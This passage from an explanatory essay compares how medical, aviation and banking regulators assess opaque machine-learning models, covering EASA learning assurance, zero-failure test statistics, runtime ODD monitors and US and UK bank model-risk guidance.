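The breakdown by machine reveals a larger problem. The model finds 256 of 270 pneumonias on images from portable machines (95%), but 110 of 180 on images from fixed ones (61%). Staff use portable machines for patients too ill to move, so the model may have learned to recognise the machine. Alternatively, pneumonia may simply be easier to see in very ill patients. Either way, at a hospital where only 20% of pneumonia patients have a portable X-ray, the expected sensitivity is

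0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 61% = 68%.

A hospital can do this calculation before buying if the labelling includes the results for each machine. The file does not show whether reordering the queue helps patients, because the manufacturer tested only whether the model flags the right images. It also contains no results from the hospital's own patients.

Suppose the FDA clears the device and the manufacturer later retrains the model for the fourth make of machine. The device's change control plan requires a sensitivity of at least 80% on images from two new hospitals. If the retrained model reaches only 77%, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. At 83%, the manufacturer can send it to every customer without asking the FDA again. A hospital that tested the original model in silent mode then needs to repeat the test, because it now has a different model.

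## What aviation and bank regulators require

Medical regulators accept test results for a model whose reasoning nobody can interpret. Aviation regulators have traditionally been stricter, requiring engineers to justify every line of an aircraft's software. Bank supervisors have long asked banks to show both that a model predicts well and that its design makes sense. Opaque models are hard to justify in these ways, so regulators in both industries have had to work out what other evidence they will accept.

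### Why a learned model does not fit ordinary certification

Makers of airborne software usually follow a standard called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. They write down what the software must do, break this into detailed requirements and write code for each one. Suppose a warning must sound when an aircraft descends below 500 feet with its wheels up. An engineer writes a few lines of code that check the altitude and the wheels, and a tester tries altitudes above and below 500 feet. A reviewer can trace any line to the requirement it serves. Testers also record which code runs during the tests. If some of it never runs, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

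This method doesn't work for a neural network that detects other aircraft in camera images. Nobody can fully specify which patterns of pixels count as an aircraft, so developers supply labelled examples instead. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers fitted in training, and no individual weight implements a particular requirement. The code does the same multiplication and addition whatever the network has learned, and nearly all of it runs on every image, so a single picture could give almost complete code coverage.

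*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) notes that machine learning has spread widely in industries such as entertainment and retail, where failures are not catastrophic. In aviation, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning systems with confidence.

### Learning assurance

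The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its alternative "learning assurance." A manufacturer shows that its data represent the conditions of use, that it controlled the training process, and that the finished model performs as required on new inputs from those conditions.

EASA worked out much of the method with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight software. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on the second joint project, which ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and used a camera system for spotting other aircraft. Engineers traditionally draw software development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and verification on the way up. The joint projects added steps for data and training in the middle, turning the V into a W.

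For the camera system, the developers would start with the operating conditions and the required detection rate. They would then collect and label images that match those conditions, and keep separate sets for training, choosing between models and the final test. Before training, they would fix the metrics, the candidate designs and the rule for choosing a winner. They would run only the chosen model on the test set, and report its failures to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole aircraft.

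The developers then convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer. This can change its behaviour, for instance if they round the weights to save memory, so they have to verify its accuracy again on the final hardware, along with its speed and memory use. Finally, an independent reviewer checks whether the developers used the data correctly and whether the data match the original requirements.

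A reviewer can now trace each operating condition to images and test results. But if the written operational design domain (ODD) omits low sun reflected off snow, the data can meet every requirement and still contain no such images. Even for listed conditions, there may be little evidence, as in the coverage study of VerticalCAS.

EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* extends this work to systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that work in a team with one (Level 2). It lists "limits to human comprehension" of a model's behaviour among the challenges EASA wants to address. It still covers explanation, with separate sections for people who develop a system or examine it after use and for people who operate it. Another section covers reducing the risks that remain.

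Manufacturers also need to know what evidence will satisfy each objective. EASA managed a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to identify concrete means of compliance for learning assurance. Airbus Protect and two French partners, LNE and Numalis, carried out the work. Some of the answers still depend on judgement. For example, Werner and colleagues' ODD was much more detailed than MLEAP's, but nobody has shown how much detail is enough.

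### The state of the European rules and the joint standard

The guidance for Levels 1 and 2 is a concept paper that EASA describes as neither definitive nor detailed. Until formal rules exist, EASA can refer to it when agreeing conditions for a particular project. As a step towards such rules, the agency opened a consultation in November 2025 on NPA 2025-07, a first proposal on trustworthy AI that does not bind manufacturers.

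Industry is writing a companion standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International has worked on AI in aviation since 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025. In August 2025, the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still lists ED-324 among almost 150 standards under development.

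EUROCAE has planned several documents to accompany the main one, including supporting information and an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The target date for both was June 2027.

### What a run without failures proves

Learning assurance relies heavily on tests, so it matters how much a successful test can prove. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in n trials is

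(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this probability 5%. For small p, that gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. To show that it is below 1 in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000 trials without a failure, or about 474,000 trials if one fails.

A good model can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 200,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 trials without a failure. A developer who wants a good chance of passing needs a model far better than the target. A model with a failure rate of 1 in a million has a 74% chance of passing.

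The customary limit for failures that would destroy an airliner is about one per billion flight hours. Proving by testing alone that a system meets this limit would take 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would need about 820 years.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. A camera that records 30 images a second takes 3,000 in 100 seconds, but if the network recognises an aircraft in one of them, it will probably recognise the same aircraft in the next. Suppose the 3,000 images come from 30 encounters, and the network either succeeds or fails throughout each one. The tester then has only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to 9.5%.

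Nor does the limit apply to conditions that the tester did not sample. In an invented example, 1% of flights meet fog but all 3,000 trials took place in clear weather. The tests are compatible with failure on every foggy flight, so the overall limit is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 100% = 1.1%.

If 30 of the 3,000 trials had taken place in fog, the limit for fog alone would still be 9.5%. More flights in clear weather would not lower it.

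Developers can also spoil the result by using the test set to choose between models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure. If a developer tries 20 such models, each on an independent test set, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Cima and colleagues warn that developers must carefully control how they evaluate several models on the test set, because doing so can invalidate the guarantee.

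### Sharing the burden with other systems

Since nobody can run billions of trials, designers try to demand less of the model. They can add a second system that also warns of other aircraft, for instance by receiving radio signals from their transponders. In an invented example, the camera model misses 1 aircraft in 1,000 and the radio system misses 1 in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss the same aircraft once in

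1,000 × 100 = 100,000 encounters.

Testers could support these two rates with 3,000 and 300 failure-free trials, instead of the 300,000 needed for the model alone. Each limit has its own 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is lower, but still at least 90%.

Independence is the weak point. Some small aircraft carry no transponder, and small aircraft are also harder to see. If a tenth of the model's misses involve aircraft without transponders, the rate at which both systems miss is

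0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109,

or about 1 in 9,200, which is 11 times the intended rate. Separate tests of the two systems would not reveal this. Testers have to examine the cases in which one of them fails and see what the other does.

The same caution applies to combining successive images. If a network misses an aircraft in 20% of images and the misses are independent, it misses five in a row only 0.03% of the time. But in haze, an aircraft that is invisible in one image will often be invisible in the next four. CoDANN II covers how to integrate a network with such tracking and how to divide the required level of assurance between the network and the other components.

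A runtime monitor checks in flight whether the model is operating in suitable conditions. According to Cima and colleagues, a model's performance can be guaranteed only if its inputs come from the distribution identified during development. Some monitors use the out-of-distribution scores described earlier. Others compare sensor readings with the written limits of the ODD.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has flight-tested a monitor for an operational design domain (ODD). The example ODD that Torens and Gupta describe sets an altitude range, a geographical boundary and permitted hours, which a monitor could check using an altimeter, a satellite position and a clock. Each check is a simple rule, so engineers can write requirements for it and trace them to code. This allows conventional software to check the operating conditions of a component that engineers cannot certify by conventional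 means. A flight test can show whether the monitor receives its readings and reacts in time, but not how often the model errs when every reading is within its limits.

In another invented example, a model fails on 0.05% of encounters inside its ODD and 20% outside it, and 1% of encounters occur outside. Without a monitor, the overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.05% + 0.01 × 20% = 0.25%.

If a monitor catches 95% of the encounters outside the ODD and hands control to a pilot who deals with them safely, the rate falls to 0.06%. More than four-fifths of the remaining failures occur inside the ODD, so even a perfect monitor would lower the rate only to about 0.05%. The monitor also can't detect a condition that it has no sensor for or that nobody specified in the ODD.

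A monitor that checks for the model's errors directly could reduce those remaining failures, but it is harder to test. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of errors, a tester needs to see it catch about 300 errors without missing any. If the model errs once in 1,000 encounters, collecting 300 errors takes about 300,000 encounters, as many as the original target required. Testers can produce errors artificially, but these may be easier to catch than real ones.

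### The American bank guidance of 2011

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on managing the risks of using models, usually called by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. According to the guidance, model risk grows with a model's complexity, the uncertainty of its inputs, the breadth of its use and its potential impact.

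The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017, and the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) reproduces the text. The guidance divides validation into three parts.

To assess a model's conceptual soundness, validators review the evidence for the method and the choice of variables, check that the data represent the bank's customers or markets, and compare the model with alternatives. They also change the inputs, one at a time and together, to see whether the output changes as expected.

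Ongoing monitoring establishes whether changes in products, customers or markets require a new or adjusted model. Staff check the data feeds and code, and compare the model's results with a benchmark, such as a credit bureau's data. They also study overrides, cases where someone overrules the model. If overrides are frequent, or consistently improve on the model's results, the model probably needs revision.

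In outcomes analysis, the bank compares the model's predictions with what happened. One form, back-testing, uses data from a period not used to develop the model. The FDIC text states that holdout samples are not a substitute for back-testing. The online shop example shows why, since its held-out customers came from before the promotion and could not show how the model would do afterwards.

Suppose a bank's model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default this year (invented numbers). If defaults are independent, the bank should see between about 173 and 227 of them in 95% of years. A total of 260 would call for an investigation. But defaults are not independent, since a recession affects many borrowers at once, so for some purposes the year is closer to one trial than to 10,000. A bank that has gone five years without a bad surprise can apply the zero-failure calculation to those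 years:

1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 45%.

Even if the years are independent, this record is compatible with a bad surprise in almost half of all years. The 2011 guidance warned that risk estimates can become too optimistic in calm periods, and called for tests under conditions outside the range of ordinary expectations.

Outcomes analysis has another gap in lending, because the bank learns whether accepted applicants repay but not whether rejected ones would have. If the model wrongly rejects most applicants from one group, the loans it approves may still perform exactly as predicted.

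The guidance relied on "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people with the competence to find problems, the incentive to report them and enough influence to have them fixed. Regulators expected banks to review each model at least once a year.

### What replaced it in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps the three parts of validation but gives banks more freedom. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

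The new text drops the annual review and lets the timing of validation depend on the model. It also omits the statement that holdout tests cannot replace back-testing. Tests on later data are now one option among several, and outcomes analysis can consist of tests that developers ran while building the model. A bank could therefore follow the new text with weaker evidence about future performance than the old text called for. Banks can still back-test, and the agencies still describe monitoring for changes in customers and markets.

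The new guidance covers conventional statistical models and AI models, except generative AI and AI agents. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said a request for information on banks' use of AI would follow. In June, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that examiners were asking banks about AI in lending and other high-risk areas, and relying on existing frameworks instead of new rules.

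On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess the excluded systems. The framework imposes no new requirements on banks, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. An opaque credit-scoring model that is not generative is still covered by the April guidance, as Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) explains.

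The OCC's framework also rates whether someone can trace an output to a rationale that satisfies the bank's legal duties, such as sending adverse action notices, which tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. This duty is separate from whether the model will work next year. A bank could give an accurate reason for each rejection and still have a model that fails in a recession.

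### The British principles

The United Kingdom's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, published its principles in supervisory statement SS1/23. They took effect on 17 May 2024 and apply to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. They cover every type of model that informs business decisions, whatever the technology and whether or not the bank built it.

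The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) asks banks to record each model's operating boundaries, which are the range of the data used to fit the model, including how the variables vary together. For example, if a model's data include unemployment of up to 9% and interest rates of up to 6%, but no year when both were that high, a year with both would be outside the boundaries even though each value is within its range. Operating boundaries resemble an ODD, but they are based on the available data rather than the conditions in which the bank needs the model. The PRA tells banks to presume that the risk is higher when they extrapolate beyond the boundaries, for instance in a severe recession.

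Developers should test a model on past data from varied economic conditions and on plausible future scenarios, and find out where its performance becomes unacceptable. Those who later monitor the model apply thresholds based on the tests used in development. When a model falls short, the bank can adjust its outputs or restrict its use. The bank should report results with and without any adjustment, so managers can see how much the results depend on it. Repeated adjustments for the same problem may indicate that the model's design is flawed.

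The PRA distinguishes interpretability, which is how easily someone can predict what a model will do, from explainability, which is how well people can understand its workings in non-technical terms. Poor explainability doesn't disqualify a model, but it can raise the model's complexity rating, and the bank should then examine the model more rigorously and more often.

### Whether an opaque model can be conceptually sound

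Under the 2011 text, conceptual soundness can mean that someone can say why each input should predict the outcome, a standard that a model with thousands of interacting inputs usually fails. It can also mean that the bank chose a suitable method, used representative data and tested the result thoroughly, in which case an opaque model can pass. The text supports both readings because it calls for evidence behind the theory and the variables but allows that evidence to be empirical.

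The 2026 text makes the more permissive reading easier to defend. The Federal Reserve accepts that a review of theory may be less practical for some models than "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". Neither fully replaces that review. Post-hoc explanations can misdescribe a model, as critics of their use in medicine point out. Benchmarking gives little protection if both models learned from the same data. The 2011 guidance warned that close agreement with a benchmark can give a bank "a false degree of comfort".

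Suppose a bank fits an opaque model to loans from years when the government gave relief payments to people who lost their jobs. Losing a job hardly affected repayment in those years, so the model gives it little weight. The model passes a holdout test, agrees with a benchmark fitted to the same years, and passes a back-test on a later year when the payments continued. But its predictions fail when the payments end.

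A validator who had asked why the model almost ignored unemployment might have foreseen this. Interpretability measures could have prompted the question by showing this pattern across thousands of borrowers, even if they described individual predictions inaccurately. Someone would still have needed to know about the payments. The validator could also have found the problem without interpreting the model, by listing what was unusual about the period and testing the model on loans from before the payments began.

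The 2026 guidance acknowledges that suppliers may withhold code, data and methods from a bank that buys a proprietary model, but still advises the bank to learn what it can about the design and to analyse the outcomes. The PRA expects a bank to validate its own use of the model and to monitor the model using the bank's own outcomes. Hospitals do much the same when they run a purchased model in silent mode.

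### What each regime accepts instead of an explanation

| | European aviation | American banks, from 2026 | British banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main substitute for readable reasons | Evidence that the data cover the ODD, a controlled training process and tests on the final hardware | Interpretability measures or comparison with other models | Sensitivity tests, comparison with other models and closer review of complex ones |
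| Conditions of use | ODD | Stated purpose and known limitations | Operating boundaries |
| Checks during use | Monitoring of inputs and conditions in flight | Outcomes analysis and monitoring | Monitoring against thresholds based on development tests |
| Response to poor performance | Fallback to a pilot or another system | Adjust, recalibrate or rebuild | Adjust the outputs, restrict use or rebuild |
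| Status | Concept paper, with formal rules in preparation | Guidance that supervisors do not enforce | Supervisory expectations |

The aviation approach requires the most evidence before use, and it is the only one of the three designed mainly to stop a model from acting on unsuitable input. Bank supervisors depend more on comparing predictions with outcomes. This works well for credit cards, where a bank may see thousands of missed payments within months, but poorly for 30-year mortgages or rare financial crises.

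Model errors also have different consequences in banking and aviation. The 2011 bank guidance suggested that banks could hold extra capital against losses from their models' mistakes. An aircraft has no equivalent reserve, so before it carries passengers, its designers must show that a pilot or another system can deal with the model's errors in time.
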